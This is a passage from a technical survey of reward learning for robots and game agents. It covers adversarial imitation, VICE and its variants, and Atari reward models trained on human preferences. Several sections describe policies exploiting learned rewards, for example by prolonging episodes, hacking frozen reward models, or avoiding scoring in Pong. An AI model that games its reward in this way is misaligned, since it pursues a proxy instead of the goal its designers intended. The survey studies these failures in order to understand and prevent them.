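| Ant (four-legged walker), 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,052 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

In behavioural cloning, a small mistake takes the policy to a state outside the recordings, where it is likely to make a larger one. GAIL trains the policy in the simulator, so the policy learns how to return to the recorded states. But GAIL did worse than cloning on Reacher, a task in which a simple arm moves to a target. With four recordings, it averaged −67, below the −43 of a random policy, although its results varied widely between runs.

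GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training the simulated humanoid took 1,500 iterations of 50,000 steps each, or 75 million steps, which would be impractical on a real robot.

### A reward that outlasts the loop

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that people could use again when the surroundings change. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, keeps the loop but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

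D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The software already has this number, so only f has to be learned. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 as before, which now requires exp(f) = π(a|s). So even though D no longer holds any information, f gives the logarithm of the probability of each of the demonstrator's actions.

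This f is still a poor reward in a new place, because it favours an action simply for being what the demonstrator would have done in the old one. If someone moves a wall, f goes on rewarding steps towards the old gap. Fu and colleagues therefore split it:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are the potential shaping from the previous section. During training, h absorbs the part of f that depends on how the environment works, and g is kept as the reward.

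Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to an added constant, but only under several conditions. The true reward must depend on the state alone, which excludes a driver who dislikes making sharp turns regardless of where they lead. Each action must have a predictable outcome. The demonstrator must behave as the maximum-entropy model assumes, and training must reach its optimum. Finally, if two states count as linked when some third state can lead to either in one step, a chain of links must join every pair of states.

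In their main test, the experimenters trained a simulated ant to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on g learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The GAIL policy from the intact ant scored −58.8, but it was not retrained, since GAIL leaves no reward to retrain on. In a maze whose opening moved from the left to the right, only AIRL with a reward based on states alone reached the goal consistently.

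Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance. On an unaltered half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. The demonstrator scored 1,811.

### Earning more by taking longer

An unknown constant in the reward is harmless if all episodes are the same length. But if the policy can end an episode or prolong it, the constant can determine which it does.

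Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that GAIL has this problem whatever the discriminator learns. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive for every D between 0 and 1, while the time after an episode ends gives zero reward. At D = 1/2, each extra step adds 0.69, so a policy can increase its total reward by delaying the end of the episode. Some versions of the method use log D instead, which is always negative. Each step at D = 1/2 then subtracts 0.69, and a walking robot can lose less reward by falling over to end the episode early.

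Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator goes from start to middle to goal. The policy goes back to the start once before finishing. The best discriminator for this policy gives the following rewards:

| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of policy's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
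| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as not the expert's, so its reward is zero. But the detour lets the policy collect the 0.69 for the first move twice. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a discounted return of 1.78, and the detour 2.44.

The detour would stop being profitable only if the final move earned about 50 times as much as the first. Updating the discriminator moves the rewards toward that ratio, because a policy that circles more often makes the final move a smaller share of its steps. If the policy circles n times per episode, the best discriminator's reward for the final move is log(n + 2), which reaches 50 times 0.69 at around 10¹⁵ circles.

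To test how much the reward's sign alone could achieve, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. Without any demonstrations, the robot scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Falling ends the episode in this task, so a constant positive reward teaches the robot to stay upright. Some of GAIL's success on the ant and the humanoid may have the same cause, but this explanation may not apply to the half-cheetah, whose episodes always run to full length.

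The bias hurt performance when a simulated arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, which people recorded using a virtual-reality headset, the arm failed completely with the reward −log(1 − D).

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an artificial "finished" state for the time after each recording or run ends. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. When the policy matches the demonstrator, being finished also earns about 0.69 a step. If the policy takes longer than the demonstrator, it spends less time finished, so D for that state rises above 1/2 and the reward for being finished increases. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

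Another common remedy is to make every episode the same length. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated robots in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, but not for a set of small arcade games, where fixed-length episodes made performance much worse. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is because the reward is mostly negative in them, so the player gets a higher total reward by losing early.

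### Memorised block positions

The recordings can differ from the policy's runs in ways unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In a task where the arm had to lift a red block, GAIL with an added safeguard, described below, scored about 165 out of 200. With two more blocks on the table, which the arm could ignore, the score fell to about 30.

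The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It could use those positions to label any image correctly, whether or not the arm had lifted anything, and the arm could not make the blocks in its own episodes start in the same places. Two checks support this account. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. In a separate run, they started the arm's practice episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use starting position to tell the two apart, and the arm's performance improved greatly.

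Here the discriminator has learned a shortcut that leaves the policy with a reward too weak to learn from, so the policy is not exploiting its reward by the definition used so far. The problem also tends to get worse as the policy improves. Early on, a raised block is good evidence that an image came from the demonstrator. Once the arm can lift the block too, only irrelevant details distinguish the policy's images from the demonstrator's.

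The safeguard, which Żołna and colleagues call actor early stopping, restarts a practice episode when the discriminator's scores have stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This keeps successes rare in the policy's data, so the discriminator can keep classifying them as typical of the demonstrator. The safeguard was enough with one block but not with three.

The full method also uses the first ten frames of each demonstration and each practice episode. Nothing relevant to the task has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets of frames must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator tells these frames apart at least as well as chance, training reverses its objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns whatever differences it was using. The score with three blocks rose to about 180. The method also still worked when the demonstrator's gripper was a different colour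 from the policy's, a change that made GAIL perform worse.

Random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images were also essential. Without them, the full method scored only about 10 with three blocks. Stronger general-purpose restrictions on the discriminator would not replace the early frames, because it has to detect block positions to determine whether the arm has lifted the right one. Using the early frames requires knowing where in the recordings the irrelevant differences appear. For example, they would not reveal a demonstrator's sleeve that came into view only near the end.

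*SeMAIL* (2023) reports the same failure with video backgrounds. When the demonstrator and the policy moved in front of different videos, an earlier method's discriminator gave the policy scores near zero. *SeMAIL* trains a model to separate the moving body from the background and passes only the body to the discriminator, whose scores then settled near 0.5.

### What updating corrects

When a policy fails by leaning a book against the shelf, a discriminator trained alongside it learns to give those images a lower score, because they are labelled as the policy's behaviour. A fixed success classifier is never updated this way. Since the failures are collected during training, nobody has to photograph them all in advance. For this reason, some robot systems use the same method with success images instead of full demonstrations.

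The correction takes time. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the loop to text, warns that with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator can fall behind the policy and leave the reward open to hacking. Its remedies are several discriminator updates per policy update, a store of older examples, and a cap on reward size. Without the older examples, the discriminator could stop detecting an earlier exploit, and the policy could return to it.

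A discriminator can also become overconfident early in training, when the policy still performs poorly. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how it can then score every attempt so similarly that the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Confident mistakes can instead make the reward too large. GAIL's reward is 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999, so one poor action with a score near 1 can dominate an update. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that caps the reward to prevent this.

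Even a discriminator that is always up to date with the policy can correct only the differences between the policy and the recordings that show up in its inputs. If it received joint angles but no images, an arm that mimed the demonstrator's movements without holding a book would score 1/2, the same as a perfect imitator. If the demonstrator dropped the book in one recording out of twenty, a perfect imitator would drop it just as often, and a policy that never dropped it would look less like the demonstrator. Updating the discriminator also cannot remove the bias towards long or short episodes, because that bias comes from the formula that turns D into a reward. If irrelevant details distinguish the policy from the recordings, more updates let the discriminator rely on those details more heavily.

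The discriminator's score is also a poor measure of progress, because a value near 1/2 may mean that the policy has succeeded or that the discriminator has failed. Distinguishing these two cases requires the ground-truth reward.

### Stability and reuse since 2025

Chirra and colleagues looked for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They gave a language model pairs of existing formulas and asked it to combine them, trained a policy with each result, and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the demonstrator. After 200 candidates on a small version of Space Invaders, the best was

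r(x) = ½ × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x = log D − log(1 − D), which for the best discriminator equals log(p_E/p_π). This reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it almost vanishes for behaviour typical of a random policy. At x = −2 it is about 0.002, compared with 0.13 for GAIL's reward. Chirra and colleagues suspect that these small payments for near-random behaviour are part of what makes GAIL unstable.

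On the game used for the search, the new formula's average score was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. It also did better on two other games and, by most measures, on a set of simulated robots. However, it beat GAIL under only three of five ways of restraining the discriminator, and it has no theoretical guarantee. Its reward is never negative, so it still favours long episodes, which suits games where a player must survive to score.

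The loop is still used to make simulated humanoids move naturally. *Adversarial motion priors*, a method from 2021, gives the discriminator short stretches of movement and uses its output as a reward for style, alongside a separate reward for the task. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on this method and also updates the discriminator throughout training. The discriminator's scores can still be erratic. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) stopped updating a walking humanoid's policy but kept training the discriminator, and the scores for the policy's movements still varied widely.

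Other methods stop updating the reward model so that they can reuse it. *PFM-HR* (2026) trains a model on a large collection of humanoid poses and then freezes it, so that the same model can help train many policies. According to *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026), an earlier method called SMP also gets its reward from a reusable model of movement, whereas *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* fits a new reward to the current policy during training. Freezing the model keeps its output from drifting towards 1/2 and avoids the need for a new discriminator for each task. But if a policy finds an unnatural pose that the model scores highly, no later update will lower the score.

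## Success classifiers that teach a robot from example images

The simplest way to teach a robot from example images is to train a success classifier once, freeze it, and use the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the reward. Singh and colleagues call this the naive classifier, and it failed at all three tasks they tried on a real robot.

Most problems with success classifiers come from the failure images, because someone has to choose them before the policy exists. Suppose a robot is learning to shelve a book, and the failure images come from an arm that moves at random and rarely gets near the shelf. The classifier can then separate successes from failures by whether the gripper is near the shelf. While the policy is training, it happens to hold the book right in front of the camera. The classifier was trained on no images like this, and it outputs 0.95. The reward is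 the log of that output, about −0.05. Because the log of a probability can't exceed 0, a policy that goes on to shelve the book gains at most 0.05 per step and risks dropping the book.

### Events in place of rewards

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. VICE still gets its reward from a classifier but changes what the policy maximises and where the failures come from. They describe a task by an event, such as "the book is in a slot", which either happens at a time step or does not. The classifier estimates p_t, the probability that the event happens at step t. The user chooses a query, which specifies when the event should happen.

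The ALL query requires the event at every step. An attempt scores log p₁ + log p₂ + …, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p as the reward, apart from a bonus for varied actions. It suits continuous tasks such as balancing on a unicycle. The ANY query requires the event at least once before the attempt ends, which suits tasks that a robot can finish. The learner computes the score backwards from the last step:

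Q_t = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) × exp(Q_{t+1}) )

Either the event happens now, or it does not and may still happen later. The two queries can rank the same attempts differently:

| Attempt | p at three steps | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers near the slot | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | log 0.125 = −2.08 | log 0.875 = −0.13 |
| Starts far away, then inserts the book | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | log 0.009 = −4.71 | log 0.919 = −0.08 |

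ANY gives a higher score to the attempt that completes the task, but it can also turn a doubtful image into a near-certain success. If the arm hovers for ten steps and the classifier gives each image a 0.5 probability of success, the formula puts the probability of at least one success at 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. This treats the steps as ten independent chances, but the images are practically identical, so the classifier is wrong about all of them or none.

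Fu and colleagues first tested the queries with hand-written event probabilities based on the distance to a target. A simulated arm throwing a block came within 0.25 of the target with ANY and 0.36 with ALL, while the average distances were nearly equal. The difference in closest distance is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between the five trials. Their other test, with a running robot, is harder to interpret because the smallest distance they report for ALL, 2.01, is larger than the average, 1.33.

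### The policy's own states as failures

Nobody can write such probabilities by hand for camera images, so VICE learns them from success examples. It uses the same loop as adversarial imitation, except that the discriminator compares the policy's states with success examples instead of demonstrations, and the policy trains for the chosen query. The user doesn't need to supply examples of failure, because every state the policy visits counts as one.

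For the book in front of the camera, suppose that 0.001 of the success examples resemble it, perhaps because the gripper hid the slot in a few of them. The best discriminator, from the previous section, divides this share by the sum of the examples' share and the policy's share. As the policy visits the state more often, the reward falls:

| Share of the policy's states | Best D | log D |
|---|---|---|
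| 0.001 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | −2.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | −3.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | −5.30 |

The naive classifier would give a reward of −0.05 in every row. With VICE, the policy can still find the exploit, but the reward for it falls as the policy relies on it more.

The published algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D) instead of log D, which also comes to about −5.3 in the last row. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE, 2018), one reviewer objected that the theorems call for the log-probability of the event alone. The form of the discriminator, which VICE takes from AIRL, explains most of this difference. With D = p / (p + π), where π is the probability that the policy takes the action, the reward is log p − log π. The first term is the reward in the theorem for the ALL query, and the second is the bonus for varied actions. The match is only approximate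 because the derivation ignores how the policy changes which states it visits.

Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on simulated tasks: a naive classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy, VICE, and a true success signal that was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs.

| Task and query | Naive classifier | VICE | True success signal |
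|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant, a four-legged robot, started 3 metres from its goal. With the naive classifier and the ANY query, it ended up farther away. The policy may have found a false positive somewhere else, or the reward may have been too weak to learn from, but we can't tell which from the distances alone.

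VICE outperformed the true signal on the ant task and on the pusher task, in which an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The true signal was accurate but gave no reward until the robot reached the goal region, whereas the learned reward could rise on the way there. On the pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder. The true signal was better in the easier maze, where the robot found the goal without such guidance.

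### Real successes labelled as failures

VICE also labels the policy's real successes as failures. This does no harm if they resemble the examples and occur about as often, because D then settles near 1/2. But suppose the arm learns to put the book into a slot that hardly appears in the user's photographs, so that the examples' share is 0.001 and the policy's share is 0.2. The reward is then −5.3, the same as for blocking the camera, because it depends only on these shares and not on whether the book is in a slot.

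The robot can also lose reward for a kind of success that the user photographed. Suppose half the examples show the book in the left slot and half in the right, and the policy always chooses the left. Among finished placements, the classifier's output D is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3, for the left slot and 1 for the right. The log reward is −1.10 on the left and 0 on the right, so training pushes the arm away from a slot in which it always succeeds. This helps if the user wants the arm to use both slots, but most people who ask for a book in any free slot don't care which one it uses.

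A discriminator trained on only a few dozen photographs can memorise them and reject every other image, much as the one in the block-lifting experiments memorised where the blocks lay. In the experiments above, Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for the ant, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pusher. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE often needs around 50,000 example images and millions of time steps of practice.

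### Asking a person about the highest score

Singh and colleagues made VICE practical for a real robot by having a person label a few of the policy's states during training. Their method, VICE-RAQ, adds reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). At fixed intervals, the software picks one image from the robot's recent practice, and the user labels whether it shows a success.

A standard choice in active learning, the study of which examples people should label, is the example the classifier is least sure about, with a success probability p near 0.5. Singh and colleagues report that this worked poorly, though they give no figures. They instead ask a person to label the state with the highest p since the last query. Training pushes the policy towards such states, and only a state that the classifier accepts can be a false positive. This is a reason to label a state with p = 0.95 before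 one with p = 0.5, even though a label for the second might improve the classifier's overall accuracy more. Most states near 0.5 are also failures, because failures are common, so labelling them would use up the person's time and yield few new successes.

RAQ without VICE adds every labelled image to the classifier's training data, so a "no" answer to a query directly corrects a false positive. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because the policy's states already count as failures, but a "yes" adds the image to the success examples. The queries in VICE-RAQ therefore mainly correct cases where VICE has counted a real success as a failure.

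Suppose the user starts with 80 photographs, none of which shows the book in the middle slot, and a fifth of the policy's states now show it there. After the user answers "yes" to one image of the book in the middle slot, 1 of 81 examples shows it there, and the optimal classifier's log D for such images is about −2.8. After five such answers, the share is 5 of 85, and log D rises to −1.5. This correction works only if the software asks the user about those images. It may never ask about a success whose score has already fallen, because it picks the highest-scoring image in each interval.

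Three further changes made the method more practical. The original VICE discarded its recordings after each update, while VICE-RAQ stores them and trains on them repeatedly, which also keeps old exploits among the failures after the policy has abandoned them. VICE needed an action with each success example, but a photograph doesn't contain one, so Singh and colleagues add an action that the current policy would take. Finally, they blend pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. This technique, called mixup, makes the score rise gradually instead of jumping at a boundary. It helped greatly in simulated door opening and ball lifting but slightly hurt performance in pushing.

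### A mug, a cloth and a book

Singh and colleagues tested four methods on a real robot arm that received only camera images. They supplied 80 images of success for each task and measured success over 10 trials.

| Task | Naive classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ | Queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 | About 90 minutes |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | About 4 hours |
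| Put a book into a free slot | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 | About 3 hours |

Treating the states the policy visited as failures was enough for the cloth, but it never succeeded with the mug. Using only the labels worked better with the mug but failed with the book. A few dozen labels may be too few to rule out all the ways of misplacing a book, though the experiment didn't test this. Combining the two methods succeeded in all 30 trials.

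Ten trials give only a rough success rate, and they don't show how often training would work if repeated. The simulated experiments give a better idea of this because Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task. VICE and RAQ each solved some tasks in some runs but not others, while VICE-RAQ was much more consistent. In one task described on their project page, the arm had to open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and VICE-RAQ succeeded nearly every time.

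In the bookshelf task, the trained policy usually put the book into the nearest free slot, so it used different slots from different starting positions. A reward based on a single goal photograph would not have allowed this.

For the cloth-draping task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and a chosen end position, which the robot can measure without a camera. The policy exploited this reward by moving the arm straight to that position, which left the box uncovered because no straight movement drapes the cloth.

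The comparison isn't entirely fair, since this policy also received no camera images and could not have reacted to the cloth. But images alone would probably not have made it succeed. The quickest way to reduce the distance is to move in a straight line, whether or not the robot can see, so the reward favoured the wrong movement.

### Predicting success without a separate reward

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) dropped the separate reward in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains one classifier to predict whether the policy will succeed, and the policy chooses the actions with the highest predicted chance of success.

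For each state and action, the classifier outputs a number C, and the odds C/(1 − C) estimate the chance of future success, with later successes counting for less. Training pushes C towards 1 on the user's success examples. For every other recorded move, it pushes the odds towards γ times the odds at the next state. If the next state has odds of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the target odds for the current move are 0.495. High odds therefore spread backwards from the success examples to the states that lead to them, so a state on the way to success need not count as a failure just because the policy visited it.

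Eysenbach and colleagues point out that success examples alone don't determine how likely a state is to be a success, because nobody recorded how often the user visited each state. Suppose 80% of the examples show objects on a high shelf and 20% show them on a low shelf. If the user went to the high shelf four times as often, the two shelves are equally good. But the standard calculation assumes that the user visited states as often as they appear in the robot's recordings. If the robot spends 5% of its time at the high shelf and 20% at the low shelf, the ratios are 80/5 and 20/20, so the high shelf seems 16 times as good.

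The same ratio makes a state less valuable as the robot visits it more, much as in VICE, so a successful state that isn't in the example images can still be undervalued. Eysenbach and colleagues also describe a cautious version that assumes the least favourable visiting pattern. Its best policy tries to reach many of the examples, including difficult ones, so it would still work if some examples were mislabelled.

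On seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, recursive classification outperformed VICE and other methods, including versions that froze the reward before training the policy. On some tasks, such as picking up a hammer and driving in a nail, none of the other methods made any progress. Recursive classification also learned from camera images to reach for objects whose sizes differed from those in the examples. But it and every other method struggled with image-based versions of the harder tasks. Its predictions were also poorly calibrated, so a state with twice the predicted odds wasn't reliably twice as likely to lead to success.

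### Rewards for unfamiliar states

Like other discriminators, VICE's classifier can become overconfident early in training and give every state the robot reaches a score close to zero. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a classifier that keeps its scores near 1/2 where it has little data.

To score a state, Li and colleagues' method retrains the classifier twice, once with the state added to the training data as a success and once with it added as a failure. It then compares how well the two versions fit the label they were given. If the state is unlike anything in the data, both labels fit easily and the score is about 1/2. If it lies among hundreds of recorded failures, the success label fits badly and the score is low. Retraining for every state would take far too long, so they train a network in advance that approximates each retraining with a single small adjustment.

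When the classifier learns about each state separately, the score has a simple form:

score = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

Here G is the number of times the state appears among the success examples and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. A state that is not among the examples scores 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after 8 visits and 1/100 after 98. The classifier in effect gives every new state a temporary false positive, which encourages the robot to explore. The method shares a drawback with VICE, because the score of a genuine goal also falls as the policy visits it. A goal with G = 10 scores 0.92 before the first visit, 0.5 after 10 visits and 0.10 after 98.

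Besides counting, a neural network scores unfamiliar states higher if they resemble the examples. In mazes, robot-arm tasks and a task with a many-fingered hand, all simulated, *MURAL* generally learned faster than VICE or ended with better results. In one test, VICE led the robot into a dead end close to the goal in a straight line, while *MURAL* explored about 70% of the possible states and found the way round. The classifiers received positions and joint angles, not camera images, so the results show better exploration but provide little evidence about false positives in photographs.

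### Tugging, poking and unscrewing

Some failures look exactly like successes, such as a bottle whose cap is loose but looks tight. A discriminator gives identical images the same score, no matter how many times it is updated. In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) had the robot test the result physically. A second policy learns to interact with the finished object so that success and failure look different, and the image at the end of the test determines the reward.

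In one simulated task, a robot had to lock a door whose latch was on the far side, where the camera couldn't see it. The four-armed handle looked the same after every quarter turn, so its position didn't show whether the door was locked. The method first trained an ordinary policy with VICE and collected the doors it had failed to lock. It then used these doors and properly locked ones to train a second policy to test whether a door was locked. This policy learned to pull on the door, which visibly opened if it was unlocked. Finally, the method trained a new policy to lock the door, with a large reward for passing this test.

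| Success rate | Door locking (simulated) | Stacking blocks of unequal weight (simulated) | Tightening a screw (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Reward from physical tests | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| The same, testing again during use | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| Reward from the true state | 71% | 96% | 87% |

In the third row, the robot also checked its work after training and tried again if the check failed, up to ten times. It succeeded more often than the policy trained on the true state (last row) in two of the three tasks, though that policy had no chance to check and retry.

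The user has to supply physical examples of success instead of images, because the robot learns its test by interacting with them. One tightened screw was enough, since the robot could reset and reuse it. The door task took 110 locked doors, and the block task took about 7,000 stable towers, partly because even a stable tower tends to fall over when poked. In the published procedure, the testing policy stops learning before the final policy starts, so a final policy that learned to hold an unlocked door shut during the pull would keep earning the reward. The stacking test was the least accurate, classifying 85% of towers correctly, compared with 99% of doors and 98% of screws. Huang and colleagues found little or no benefit from interactive tests when an ordinary image already shows whether the task succeeded.

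### What SERL and its successors use

*SERL*, a robot-learning package from 2024, offers a choice of a fixed success classifier, VICE or a hand-written reward. It explains the danger of exploitation and recommends VICE to prevent it, but none of its three main test tasks used VICE. It lists an ordinary binary classifier for routing a cable and for moving an object between bins. For inserting a component into a circuit board, it uses a hand-written reward based on the gripper's position. That kind of reward failed with the cloth, but here the gripper held the component rigidly, so the gripper's position also determined the component's.

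The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, after 20 to 31 minutes of training for the cable and the circuit board and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved the object back and forth. This shows that a fixed classifier is not always exploited. Each policy began with 20 demonstrations, which led it towards real successes before it had much chance to explore the classifier's mistakes. This is the favourable case from the argument about ten successes among ten thousand outcomes. The short training and the arm's small working area probably also helped, although *SERL* doesn't include a comparison that would separate these causes.

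Like *SERL*, its human-in-the-loop successor trains its classifier before reinforcement learning begins, but a person can take over during training when the arm goes wrong, which keeps the policy closer to real successes. *PAKT* relies on photographs of near misses. Both methods need people to anticipate important failures or interrupt them, whereas VICE collects failures automatically and sometimes mislabels a success as a failure. Other recent systems replace the classifier for each task with a pretrained vision model that evaluates success.

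## Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model

A frozen classifier was good enough for *SERL*'s cable task and useless for Singh and colleagues' mug task, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show what freezing does. Video games allow a cleaner test because each game has a score that experimenters can hide from the learner and use as the ground truth. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine games from demonstrations and comparisons, with the on-screen score blacked out. They then froze the best reward model for each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, the new agent's predicted reward rose sharply while its real score collapsed.

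### Comparing clips of 1.7 seconds

The agent first learned by imitating an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each game. It learned to rank the expert's action above the alternatives in each recorded state. The agent then played on its own, and the software cut pairs of clips from its play, with each clip lasting 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. An annotator watched both clips and picked the better one or called a tie. If the annotator couldn't compare them, the software discarded the pair.

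The reward model is a neural network that takes the last few screens and outputs a reward. To train it on comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues add up its rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, gives the probability that the annotator prefers the first clip:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that the annotator picks the first is 73%. Training makes the annotator's choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the annotator made. This loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first clip and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second, so a surprising choice changes the network more. Annotators make mistakes, so Ibarz and colleagues assume that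 10% of answers are random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits the effect of a wrong label.

A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but not by how much. An annotator who prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10 gives the same label as one who prefers a clip worth 100 points to one worth 10. The reward model can learn that 100 is much better than 11 only if the right pairs happen to come up. Comparisons are also less useful in games where points are rare, because in most pairs neither clip earns anything and the label is a tie.

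In some runs, the software produced extra labels without an annotator. It paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better, so 500 ordinary comparisons yielded another 1,000. Like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, a reward model trained this way learns to score the demonstrator above the policy, and it also learns the demonstrator's limitations. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrations never showed the game's best trick, sending the ball through a tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

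### Nine games and 6,800 labels

After this preparation, the agent and the reward model trained together for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed. The annotator then labelled new clips from that play, and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a declining rate. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, which makes about nine hours of labelling for 50 million steps of play. They chose the clips at random because choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed had brought no improvement.

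In most runs the annotator was a program that looked up the hidden score, so the experimenters could repeat the training many times. The table shows results for six of the games with the full schedule, including automatic labels. The agents in the last column came from earlier work and received the true score throughout. For the agents with a learned reward, labels covered less than 1% of their play.

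| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Preferences and demonstrations together beat imitation alone in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent without demonstrations made no progress, because random play almost never reaches a point worth labelling. In Private Eye, labels on the agent's play seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were used too.

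The poor result in Seaquest had a different cause. The player controls a submarine that has to surface from time to time. Ibarz and colleagues had removed the breaks between episodes and replaced them with a small penalty for ending a game. Staying underwater gave the agent extra time to shoot, which gained it more than the penalty took away, so it never learned to surface.

### The same reward, frozen

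Ibarz and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn faster from a finished reward model than from one that was still changing. They took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves for these three games, each from a single run, show the predicted return rising while the true score falls sharply.

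Each frozen reward model had already helped train a successful agent, but its labels covered only that agent's behavior. A new agent learning from scratch can reach states the first agent never visited. The experiment doesn't show whether the exploits used behavior missing from the labels or behavior that the labels covered but the reward model still scored too highly.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits partly to timing. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, most reward models trained on the program's labels followed the true score well. Over 25 steps they followed it less closely, because a label applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which moment earned the points. Suppose a model gives a small reward for reaching towards a key, as well as the reward for taking it. The mistake hardly changes the total for an agent that takes the key and moves on, but an agent that reaches out and draws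 back a thousand times gets the small reward each time.

Exploitation also appeared temporarily during joint training. The true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but it later recovered. Christiano, Leike and colleagues described a related failure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which occurred when they collected labels only at the beginning of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

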